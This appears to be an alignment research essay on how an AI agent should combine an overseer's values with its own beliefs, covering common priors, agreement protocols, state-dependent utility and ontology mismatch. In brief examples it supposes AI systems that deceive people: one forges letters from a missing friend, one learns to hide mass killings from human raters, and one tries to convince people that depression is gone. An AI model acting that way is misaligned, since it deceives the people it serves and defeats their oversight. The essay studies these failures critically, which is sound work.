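The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. As Aumann reports the argument, people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. But he didn't consider the evidence conclusive, since such people may suspect each other of systematic bias.

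In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson defends common priors by tracing differences back in time. If two people's priors differ because they had different teachers, they had the same prior before they met those teachers, and their apparently different priors really resulted from different experiences. Going back far enough leaves only differences present at conception, and Aaronson asks how much confidence anyone should have in an opinion they would reverse if their genes were different.

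Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that each person has their own utility function but not that each has their own probabilities. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, both come from the individual's preferences. If an overseer is entitled to their own $U_H$, denying them their own $P_H$ requires a further argument.

Gul (1998) makes a different objection in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*. If a model only describes people's current beliefs about the world and each other, then the earlier stage at which they held the prior has no meaning. If that stage is supposed to be real, then assuming it goes beyond the Bayesian view it was meant to express. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, responded by restating the assumption in terms of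 people's current beliefs. Roughly, in finite models, people's beliefs fit a common prior unless it could be common knowledge that they all expect to gain from betting against each other.

Gul's objection has less force for someone building an AI agent, because the earlier stage can be real. The splitting result only requires the agent to start from the beliefs the overseer holds when they build it, not from a prior the overseer had at birth.

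### Where a prior came from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tried to show that rational people can't keep different priors unless they also disagree about where those priors came from. He imagines each person having a "pre-prior", $q_i$, which covers both ordinary events and which priors people will turn out to have. He then requires that

$$q_i(E \mid p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N) = p_i(E),$$

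where $p_1$ to $p_N$ are the priors that everyone received. In other words, your prior should be what you would get by starting from your pre-prior and learning which priors you and everyone else had been given.

Suppose a coin toss at birth determined which of two sisters would give old bridges a 0.9 chance of holding and which would give them 0.3. The pre-prior of the sister who got 0.9 must give a bridge a 0.9 chance of holding given this result and a 0.3 chance given the opposite one. But she knows the toss had nothing to do with the bridge, so the two probabilities should be equal, and her beliefs are inconsistent. Hanson argues that genes for optimism would raise the same problem, because siblings inherit them at random. Two astronomers who disagree about the size of the universe can satisfy his condition only if each believes that the process behind their own prior tracked the truth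 better than the other's did.

*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes the condition as treating the details of one's own creation like an update, and says the argument is not clearly right but deserves careful thought. One could reply that every prior comes from some process that nobody can fully justify, so learning that luck helped shape a prior isn't always a reason to give it up. That reply is least convincing when the luck can be traced to a specific accident. For example, if two copies of an agent disagree only because their training began with different random numbers, neither has much reason to prefer its own estimate.

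Unlike siblings, an overseer and an AI agent got their priors from very different processes. The overseer could reasonably think that careful engineering gave the agent better starting beliefs about bridges, or worse ones. But under Hanson's condition, the overseer can't consider the agent's prior the better guide and still keep their own. Once they know their own prior, nobody else's should give them any more information about the bridge. If the agent's prior does seem informative, the overseer should move toward it, as the trusted-belief rule also requires.

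Differences in priors also come in degrees. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* shows that if two priors are close by a suitable measure, probabilities that are common knowledge must also be close. It therefore rejects the claim that "anything can happen" without a common prior.

### How much talk agreement takes

Aumann's theorem doesn't specify how long people have to talk. Aaronson studied conversations in which two parties with a common prior take turns announcing their current estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1. He proved that they will be within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, after a number of messages of order

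$$\frac{1}{\delta\, \varepsilon^2}.$$

The bound for the parties to agree within 0.1 with 90% probability is on the order of 1,000 messages. It doesn't depend on how much they know, and it still holds if each message is only two bits long.

People with a common prior take each other's estimates very seriously. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice tells him her estimate is 90%. She should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, though it might be 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. As they learn from each other, the average square of their estimates rises by at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$ per message while they differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least $\delta$. Since no estimate is above 1, disagreement this large can't last for more than about $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages.

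The parties must be honest, and each must know what the other would say in every possible state. Aaronson found a way for parties with limited computing power to imitate ideal reasoners, but its running time grows exponentially in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, a quantity that is a billion in the example above. He acknowledged that the method wasn't practical.

Trading estimates can also be a poor way to share evidence. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) constructs games in which a very short exchange would be enough to choose well, but parties who trade estimates need a number of steps proportional to the number of possible observations before their agreement lasts. In the worst case, sending the observation itself takes exponentially fewer bits. A sensor reading with a million possible values fits in 20 bits, so an agent that has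 one should probably send it instead of trading estimates. The paper also finds that agreement becomes less reliable as more parties each hold a piece of the information.

### Replacing the common prior with a track record

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) drops the common prior and instead assumes that both parties are calibrated in a particular way. Its example is a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor has information it lacks, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The two take turns making predictions about each patient, and afterward both learn the outcome.

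For the agent to be calibrated in the required sense, 80% of the bridges must hold among all the cases where the overseer said 0.6 and the agent then answered 0.8 at the same point in the conversation. For every other pair of figures, the share of bridges that hold must likewise match the agent's answer. The overseer has to meet a matching condition. Over a long enough series of cases, the two will then agree within $\varepsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of them, after at most $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds each. Their final predictions will also be more accurate on those cases than either party's first ones, which doesn't follow from Aumann's theorem.

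They can also agree on what to do without exchanging probabilities. Each party names the act it believes has the highest expected utility for the human, and they stop when each considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own. This takes at most $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ rounds, regardless of the number of outcomes. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds instead of 1,000.

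Collina and colleagues showed how to convert any predictive model into one that meets its side of the condition. Nobody can convert the human in the same way, although the condition is much weaker than perfect rationality. The larger limit is that the guarantee covers a long series of cases with known outcomes, so an overseer and an agent can't use it to settle who is right about a single unprecedented crossing.

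### Talking without a common prior

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considered humans and AI agents that start from different priors. In his procedure, the parties exchange messages until their remaining beliefs could have come from a common prior. They then adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's conversations. For two parties and one task, his bound on the number of messages is of order

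$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2},$$

where $D$ is the number of possible states of the task. The term $D$ is the price of starting from different priors, and it can be enormous. A task described by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states.

Nayebi also proved that even if the parties share a prior, in some cases the number of bits must grow at least in proportion to the number of tasks, whatever procedure they use. Noisy messages and limited computing power make his bounds exponentially worse. He concludes that people and AI agents can't expect to agree about everything, however capable and willing they are.

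Even the bound of $D$ looks too optimistic. The proof assumes that as long as the parties disagree, some message will eventually surprise one of them and rule out a state. But under Nayebi's own updating rule, a message rules out only the states in which the sender would have said something else. Suppose the overseer starts at 0.3 and the agent at 0.95, and neither has any private evidence about the bridge. Each would say the same thing whether or not the bridge was sound, so neither learns anything, however many times they exchange figures. Talking can spread evidence, but removing a difference that comes only from the priors requires new evidence, or an argument like Hanson's that persuades one of them to change their prior.

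### Serving two people with different priors

When the overseer is a group, its members may have different priors as well as different values. Critch asked what policy two such people should choose for a machine they own together, and looked for policies that are Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for the other, with each person judging by their own beliefs.

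If the overseer and the agent share a prior, then by a theorem of Harsanyi's the machine can maximize a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this fails when the priors differ. In its example, a robot divides a cake between two people who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. One is 90% sure the cake will be red, and the other is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the color, but both would like the robot to give the whole cake to whoever guesses right, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from sharing. No policy with fixed weights gives both of them that much.

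According to Critch's theorem, the machine must judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs and give more weight to whoever's beliefs better predict what it observes. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, write the rule as

$$\text{weight of person } j \;\propto\; w_j \, P_j(\text{observations} \mid \text{actions}),$$

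where $w_j$ is the person's starting weight.

Suppose Nora and Sam own a truck and start with weights of 0.5 each. On each of two days, a sensor reports the bridge as either sound or faulty, and the agent then gives the truck to one of them or has them share it. To each owner, a full day with the truck is worth 30, a shared day 20, and a day without it 0. Nora expects a "sound" report with probability 0.9 each day, and Sam expects one with probability 0.6. After one "sound" report, Nora's weight is proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Sam's to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Scaled to add up to 1, their weights are 0.60 and 0.40.

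| Reports so far | Nora's weight | Sam's weight | Who gets the truck that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.60 | 0.40 | They share it |
| Faulty | 0.20 | 0.80 | Sam |
| Sound, sound | 0.69 | 0.31 | Nora |
| One of each | 0.27 | 0.73 | Sam |
| Faulty, faulty | 0.06 | 0.94 | Sam |

Nora expects 0.9 × 20 = 18 on the first day and 0.81 × 30 = 24.3 on the second, for a total of 42.3. Sam expects 24 and then 19.2, for a total of 43.2. Sharing the truck on both days would give each of them 40, so both prefer the policy with shifting weights.

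Desai and colleagues tested such an agent on a small grid. One simulated person wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that moves failed 20% of the time. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, but it turned toward goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row, when the evidence favored the first person's beliefs by a factor of about six. In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed, and the first person immediately lost all influence because they had believed this was impossible.

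The losing party may regret the arrangement. Desai and colleagues estimated what the person who wanted goal 2 would expect during the first run and found that these expectations fell sharply when the agent turned. They noted that such a person might be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch's theorem also assumes that the two people know each other's beliefs and have already decided not to change their own. Otherwise, each might treat the other's beliefs as evidence. Critch adds that people might misreport their beliefs to gain influence.

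A more basic problem is that both owners can like a policy only because at least one of them is wrong. If Nora and Sam share the truck on both days, their utilities add up to 80. Under the policy with shifting weights, they add up to 70 if both reports are "sound" and at most 70 otherwise. Like the bet on the pillow, the policy lowers the total no matter who is right, so it fails the belief-neutral criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues. Pareto optimality by people's own beliefs is therefore a reasonable condition for getting them to sign an agreement, but a weak reason to think the agreement serves them well.

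The problem disappears when the two parties have the same values and differ only in their beliefs, as an overseer and a well-aligned agent would. If both utility functions are $U_H$, an agent following Critch's rule maximizes expected $U_H$ under a weighted average of $P_H$ and $P_A$, and the weights shift through ordinary updating about whose probabilities are right. An overseer who sees bridges collapse loses trust in the agent's 0.95 in this way. Someone still has to choose the starting weights, and evidence can correct a bad choice only if it arrives before the decision that matters.

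## Whether values can be separated from beliefs

An agent that follows the agent-belief rule has to infer $U_H$ from the overseer's preferences and combine it with $P_A$. But a preference between uncertain options reflects both values and beliefs, and the same choices can fit many combinations of them.

Suppose only one of the bridge and the ferry will open tomorrow, and the overseer has to park the truck at one of them tonight. Parking at the bridge is worth 4 to the overseer if the bridge opens, parking at the ferry is worth 3 if the ferry opens, and a wrong guess is worth 0. If the overseer gives each opening a probability of 0.5, the bridge has an expected utility of 2 and the ferry 1.5. But perhaps the overseer values the bridge crossing at 2.5 and the ferry crossing at 7.5, and gives the openings probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The expected utilities are still 2 and 1.5, so nobody can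 tell from the overseer's choice which description is right.

It matters a great deal to an agent that gives the bridge a 0.6 chance of opening:

| | Overseer at 0.5 and 0.5, utilities 4 and 3 | Overseer at 0.8 and 0.2, utilities 2.5 and 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, by the overseer's probabilities | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ferry, by the overseer's probabilities | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bridge, by the agent's probabilities | 2.4 | 1.5 |
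| Ferry, by the agent's probabilities | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The agent parks at the bridge if it has learned the utilities 4 and 3, and at the ferry if it has learned 2.5 and 7.5. Any agent that puts the bridge's chance between about 0.43 and 0.75 faces the same conflict. The overseer-belief rule avoids it because it uses only the product of each probability and its utility.

An agent also avoids the problem if it starts from the overseer's prior and updates on evidence. Suppose the agent has a report that is twice as likely if the ferry will open. Updating probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 on the report gives the bridge an expected value of 1.33 and the ferry 2. Updating 0.8 and 0.2 gives them 1.67 and 2.5. The ferry is better by the same ratio in both cases. The problem arises when the agent replaces the overseer's probabilities with its own instead of updating them.

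### State-dependent utility

Economists have studied this problem for decades. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general recipe. Take any probabilities $p(s)$ and utility function $u(x)$ that fit someone's choices, pick any other probabilities $q(s)$, and define

$$u_s(x) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x).$$

Then $q(s)\,u_s(x) = p(s)\,u(x)$ in every state, so every act keeps its expected utility. This requires only that no state has zero probability. In the parking example, the recipe multiplies utilities by 0.625 if the bridge opens and by 2.5 if the ferry does.

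The new utilities are state-dependent, meaning the same payoff is worth more in some states than in others. Here it is worth four times as much if the ferry opens. That could well be true, for example if the ferry only runs when the river floods and the truck is carrying medicine.

Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective probability theory, held that people's bets reveal how probable they think an event is. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem seemed to prove this by deriving a single set of probabilities from a person's choices, but those probabilities are unique only if a payoff has the same utility in every state. The economist Edi Karni calls this condition a convention that Savage's axioms don't imply. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that even if people have numerical beliefs, no one can test whether Savage's probabilities are those beliefs.

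Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane illustrated the point in 1990 with two currencies. Suppose a trader thinks a treaty is equally likely to pass or fail. If it passes, a euro will buy one dollar, and if it fails, a euro will buy two. The trader values dollars the same in both cases, so 100 dollars if the treaty passes is as good as 100 dollars if it fails. An observer who assumes that dollars have a constant value infers that the treaty has a 1/2 chance of failing. But the trader also considers 100 euros if the treaty fails as good as 200 euros if it passes, so an observer who assumes that euros have a constant value infers a 2/3 chance.

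A commenter on *probability is real and value is complex* pointed out a practical version of this problem in finance. Analysts who price derivatives use "risk-neutral" probabilities, which combine people's beliefs about how likely events are with their attitudes to risk. Suppose traders give a recession a 20% chance and value a dollar 1.5 times as much in a recession as in good times. They will pay about 27 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if a recession comes. A government using Hanson's betting markets would misread the traders' beliefs if it took that price to mean they gave a recession a 27% chance.

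A natural way to defend Savage's assumption is to describe outcomes more fully. "Delivering medicine in a flood" and "delivering medicine in dry weather" can count as two outcomes, each with one fixed value. But Savage's method needs preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one that assigns "delivering medicine in a flood" to a state with no flood. *The Pointers Problem* objects that many of these assignments are nonsensical and that no one could observe a choice between them. Describing outcomes more fully therefore makes the assumption more plausible but less useful for inferring probabilities from real choices.

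Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, let utility depend on events, accept that the probabilities are then not unique, and give an economic reason for selecting one set. An economist who only wants to predict what the overseer will choose can use any pair of probabilities and utilities that fits the overseer's choices. The agent-belief rule requires more than a fit, because it keeps the utilities from the pair and discards the probabilities.

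### The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker built a decision theory that doesn't need Savage's impossible acts. It starts from preferences between propositions, which can be thought of as pieces of news. For example, the overseer might prefer learning that the ferry is running to learning that the bridge has been repaired. Each proposition $A$ has a probability $P(A)$ and a utility $U(A)$, which is the average utility of the ways $A$ could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Let $Q(A) = P(A)\,U(A)$.

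Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out Bolker's result on how far such preferences determine the numbers. Two pairs, $(P, Q)$ and $(P', Q')$, represent the same preferences exactly when

$$Q' = aQ + bP, \qquad P' = cQ + dP,$$

for numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that meet three conditions:

- $ad - bc > 0$, which keeps the preferences from reversing.
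- $c\,Q(T) + d = 1$, where $T$ is the proposition that is true whatever happens. This makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
- $c\,Q(A) + d\,P(A) > 0$ for every proposition $A$ that could be true, which keeps its probability positive.

Utility then becomes

$$U' = \frac{aU + b}{cU + d}.$$

If $c = 0$, this only changes the zero and the unit of the utility scale. Otherwise it changes the probabilities as well. The formulas are simpler if one sets the zero of utility at the overall average, so that $Q(T) = 0$, and keeps it there:

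$$P'(A) = P(A)\,\big(1 + c\,U(A)\big), \qquad U'(A) = \frac{a\,U(A)}{1 + c\,U(A)}.$$

A positive $c$ makes good news more probable and bad news less so, and a negative $c$ does the opposite.

*probability is real and value is complex* has an example with two paths and two possible worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The traveler starts out giving each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. The last two columns apply the transformation with $a = 1$ and $c = -0.5$:

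| Combination | $P$ | $U$ | $P'$ | $U'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.13 | 2 |
| Right path, Left World (bandits) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.38 | −0.67 |
| Left path, Right World (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.31 | −0.4 |
| Right path, Right World (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

The left path is better in both descriptions, scoring 0.25 against −0.25 in the original and 0.29 against −0.22 after the transformation. But the transformed probability of Left World is, oddly, 0.29 if the traveler goes left and 0.67 if the traveler goes right, as though the choice of path were evidence about which world this is. One commenter couldn't see how such a correlation could arise. The reply was that it is counterintuitive but follows from the theory's axioms.

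The choice of description can again change what an agent does. Suppose an agent gives Left World a 0.3 chance whichever path the traveler takes. With the original utilities, it goes right, because going right has an expected utility of 0.05 and going left has −0.05. With the transformed utilities, it goes left, because the expected utilities are 0.32 for left and 0.27 for right. The two descriptions lead to different choices only if the agent's probability for Left World is between about 0.29 and 0.33. This range is much narrower than in the parking example, though a $c$ of −0.9 would lower the bottom of it to about 0.11.

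The transformation is also more restrictive than the rescaling in the parking example. Rescaling can use a different factor for each state, as long as the new probabilities add up to 1. Here, a single number, $c$, fixes every change in probability, and the size of each change depends on how good or bad the proposition is. A proposition of average value keeps its probability, so if the overseer doesn't care how a coin lands, the probability of heads is the same in every description.

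Preferences about news can also rule out a rescaling. An overseer could be asked whether they would rather learn that the truck is at the bridge and the bridge has opened, or that it is at the ferry and the ferry has opened. An overseer who assigns these outcomes utilities of 4 and 3 prefers the bridge news, and one who assigns them 2.5 and 7.5 prefers the ferry news. Preferences about news cannot rule out a Jeffrey-Bolker transformation, because it preserves the ranking of every piece of news.

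The probabilities are fixed in one special case, when the overseer's utilities have no upper or lower limit. Then $c$ has to be 0, because any other value would make some probability negative. But Broome finds it unclear what would make a person's preferences unbounded in this sense, so a designer could hardly check whether the overseer's are.

### Values that already contain beliefs

Broome raises a further difficulty with keeping people's wants and discarding their beliefs. Savage treats a refreshing swim with friends as an outcome with its own value, but how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely they think they are to get a cramp, and to drown if they do. The same is true of any other outcome.

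The overseer's value of 10 for a quick crossing could include a hidden belief in the same way. Perhaps the crossing is worth 20 if a buyer is still waiting on the far bank and 0 if not, and the overseer thinks the two are equally likely. An agent that knows the buyer has gone home should value the crossing at 0. If it treats the 10 as a pure value, it acts on the overseer's mistaken belief about the buyer, even though it is supposed to use only its own beliefs.

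Broome considers the objection strong but perhaps not conclusive, since complete possible worlds might serve as outcomes. The formula for the agent-belief rule sums over such worlds. In practice, though, nobody can compare whole worlds, so an agent will have to learn $U_H$ from judgments about crossings and cargoes, and then work out which beliefs those judgments depend on.

### Values and irrationality

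So far the overseer has been perfectly rational, but real people make mistakes, which give an observer another way to explain any choice. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behavior. The planner includes all the person's biases, false beliefs and limits. An observer who knows the person's whole policy $\pi$ looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

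Every reward function is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$, because one can always define a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the person wants. Suppose a driver takes a truck over a bridge that is about to collapse. The driver might want to get across and wrongly believe the bridge is safe, might know it will collapse and want to lose the truck, or might want nothing in particular and cross out of habit. Watching more crossings wouldn't show which is true, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer can already predict everything the person will do.

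Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show that this favors some absurd answers:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just outputs $\pi$.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the act with the highest immediate reward.
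- The person gets a penalty for doing what $\pi$ prescribes, and always takes the act with the lowest immediate reward.

Once a program can produce $\pi$, each of these pairs takes only a few more lines. A realistic pair has to specify much more, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Comparing simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic pair from its exact opposite, in which the person wants the reverse of $R$ and plans in reverse too, because the opposite adds little more than two minus signs to the program. An agent that learned the reversed values would try to bring about what the overseer most wants to avoid.

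The proofs depend on the programming language, because one can invent a language in which the realistic pair is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann reasonably assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Their claim that realistic pairs are complicated is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The result about reversed values doesn't depend on this conjecture.

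Similar problems arise when developers train AI systems on people's choices between two answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a person's choice as depending on how good each answer is, how much attention the person pays, and a default pull toward one of them. If people pick answer A over answer B 73% of the time, the log-odds of picking A are about 1. Assuming full attention, A might be better by 1 with no default pull, or B might be better by 1 with a default pull of 2 toward A. The paper proves that any ranking of the answers can fit the data with suitable defaults, so neither a larger model nor more comparisons of the same kind can identify the right one.

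Even without irrationality, values and beliefs are hard to separate in practice. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) tried to recover known beliefs and utilities from simulated choices under uncertainty. Both estimates were imprecise, and their errors were correlated because a mistake about beliefs could offset a mistake about utilities. The paper concludes that such choices provide little information for separating the two, but it does not say that separation is impossible.

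### Evidence that could separate them

A commenter on *Policy Alignment* suggested that new information changes probabilities but not an ideal person's utilities. That difference is real, but it only partly helps to separate values from beliefs. If a report on the river leads the overseer to move the truck, an observer learns how strongly the overseer thinks the report favors the ferry. The observer doesn't learn the overseer's starting probability, because overseers who started at 0.5 and 0.8 would both move the truck after the report described earlier.

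A long public record is more useful. If the overseer knows that the bridge opened on 500 of the last 1,000 similar days, 0.5 is a much better guess of the overseer's probability than 0.8. But this assumes that the overseer's beliefs follow the record, and the agent-belief rule is supposed to help most when the overseer's beliefs are wrong.

Choices can also reveal more if people can influence which state occurs. Suppose the road crew is more likely to open the bridge if a truck is waiting there, so the bridge has a 0.7 chance of opening if the overseer parks at it and a 0.5 chance otherwise. Changing 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.8 and 0.2 means multiplying them by 1.6 and 0.4. The same factors would turn 0.7 and 0.3 into 1.12 and 0.12, but a probability can't exceed 1. Baccelli proves that no rescaling works if the acts give at least as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. The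 proof assumes that every way of exerting influence is equally burdensome, and that the value of a payoff doesn't depend on the combination of act and state.

The most obvious way to get evidence of the overseer's beliefs is to ask how likely the bridge is to open. Baccelli notes that economists who work only from observed choices exclude such reports as a matter of method, but a designer of AI systems has no reason to do the same. In the comments on *Policy Alignment*, Demski said that nothing he chose or claimed to prefer could show whether he thought some possibilities unlikely or cared little about them. This is true of claims about preferences, but "I think it's fifty-fifty" is a claim about belief. People can misjudge or misstate their own beliefs, so such a report isn't decisive, but it can make 0.8 a very poor guess at what the overseer believes.

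Assumptions about what people want can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that behavior alone doesn't determine both preferences and beliefs. But it describes a study of professional tennis players in which researchers could assume the preferences. A server wants to win the game, so a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. With some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, the researchers could infer how the players thought each serve direction would affect their chance of winning. Few decisions that people might hand to an AI agent have such clear goals.

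Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake and don't follow from observation. They leave open the possibility that an AI could learn values. People judge each other's wants and errors every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that a designer could try to give to an AI.

An agent also doesn't need a perfect separation for every decision. If it gives the bridge a 0.9 chance of opening, it should park there whether the overseer's utilities are 4 and 3 or 2.5 and 7.5. At 0.3, it should park at the ferry in both cases. It needs to find out more about the overseer only at a probability like 0.6, where a single question about the medicine might be enough.

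### Whether probabilities describe the world

All these methods assume that the overseer has beliefs that are distinct from their values. Dai's doubt about $P_H$ was more basic, because he wasn't sure what probabilities are. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, he considers four answers:

- One possible world is real, and probabilities express beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and probabilities express beliefs about which one the person is in.
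- Some worlds are more real than others, and probabilities measure how real each one is.
- All possible worlds are real, and probabilities measure how much the person cares about each one.

Dai finds something arbitrary in every answer. A prior should represent complete ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information. The Solomonoff prior, for example, depends on the programming language used to measure a program's length, and nothing seems to justify choosing one language over another. He leans toward the view that probabilities measure caring, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. *Probabilities are not the right concept* builds on Dai's work and argues that several possible definitions of probability don't really work.

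If probabilities measure caring, $P_H$ is part of what the overseer values, and an agent that replaces it with $P_A$ no longer serves the overseer's values. There would also be no hidden fact about whether the overseer's probability is "really" 0.5 or 0.8. *Policy Alignment* gives the example of an agent that cares only about love and ignores all evidence that love isn't real. We could say that it considers a world without love almost impossible, or that it doesn't care what happens in one. If probabilities instead describe the world, only one of these descriptions can be right, and an agent with better information should correct the overseer's mistakes.

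A commenter objected that the caring view would make wishful thinking rational. If there is no fact about which world is real, nothing stops a person from caring only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replied that people don't care only about such worlds. He asked whether someone convinced that all possible worlds are real would spend all their money on lottery tickets. If not, he argued, they already give more weight to simple, orderly worlds, and their choices should reflect that.

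On the caring view, evidence still determines how to revise a prior, so not every probability is a matter of taste. An agent could therefore respect the caring view and still use everything it knows about bridges, by starting from the overseer's prior and updating on its own evidence. The two views have different implications when the agent's prior differs from the overseer's and evidence can't settle the question. In that case, if probabilities measure caring, the agent should keep the overseer's prior, even if it has thought about the question far longer than the overseer.

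## How values stated in the overseer's concepts apply in the agent's world model

The agent-belief rule multiplies $P_A(s \mid \pi)$ by $U_H(s)$ for every way the world might go, $s$. This makes sense only if the overseer and the agent describe the world in the same terms. For example, an overseer who divides bridges into sound and unsound can say how good it would be to drive onto a sound one. An agent that models a bridge as thousands of bars and rivets under changing loads may have no variable for soundness, in which case it assigns probabilities to states that $U_H$ doesn't cover. Researchers call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things and properties that a world model contains.

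### Values that depend on things nobody observes

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People's eyes detect light, but people care about the trees, cars and other people they infer from it. Inferred quantities, such as a bridge's soundness or a stranger's happiness, are called latent variables. Wentworth claims that human values are mostly functions of the latent variables in people's own world models.

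People also care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may want the friend to be living happily, even if they will never find out. An AI that forged cheerful letters from the friend would not fulfill this wish. But a latent variable has a true value only if something in the world corresponds to it. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for a person who values the happiness of ghosts, if there are no ghosts.

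The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, each latent variable in a person's model corresponds to in the world or in another model, and what "corresponds" means. Wentworth is fairly confident that "tree" corresponds to something. An observer can learn about other trees by looking at one, so even an alien with a very different world model could notice the pattern. He doubts that "ghost" or "perpetual motion machine" corresponds to anything.

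An agent that uses the person's world model may make wrong predictions, but a better model may lack the variables that the person's values depend on. The overseer-belief rule takes both $P_H$ and $U_H$ from the person's model, so they always fit together. Wentworth considers a version of this rule in which people rank the actions an AI could take, and he points out that some actions may not fit into their model. Premodern people, for example, had no concept of genetic engineering. Having people rank pictures of possible outcomes is no safer. If the AI hasn't yet learned that mass killings matter, it won't draw attention to them, and it may learn that people prefer killings that stay out of the news.

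Demski's follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, gives a more ordinary example. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that produces various symptoms, but according to Demski, many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Both descriptions could fit the same patients. Connecting every pair among five symptoms takes ten links, while connecting each symptom to a hidden condition takes only five. If each symptom is either present or absent, a model that allows for every pattern requires 31 numbers, while a model with one hidden yes-or-no condition requires 11. People therefore have a good practical reason to use the smaller model even if no such condition exists.

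Suppose the overseer wants to end depression, and the agent models all the connections between symptoms but has no variable for depression. The agent shouldn't adopt the goal of convincing people that depression is gone. If it switches to the overseer's model, it loses the detailed knowledge that would have made it useful, such as which symptom to treat first to relieve the others.

### Mapping a new model onto an old one

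An early proposal came from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, which concerns an agent that outgrows its own model. The agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined through the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't fundamental, its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc's solution is a map, $\phi$, that takes each state of the new model to a set of probabilities over states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

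$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s').$$

For an overseer and an agent, the old model would be the overseer's and the new one the agent's.

To find $\phi$, de Blanc also introduces a map in the other direction, $\phi^{-1}$, which need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there what an action will do, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting in the new model directly. The same should hold in reverse, and both models should predict the same sensor readings. The search therefore minimizes

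$$\sum_x \Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) \Big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}).$$

Here $T^x$ gives the probabilities of the next state after action $x$, and $A$ gives the probabilities of each sensor reading. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

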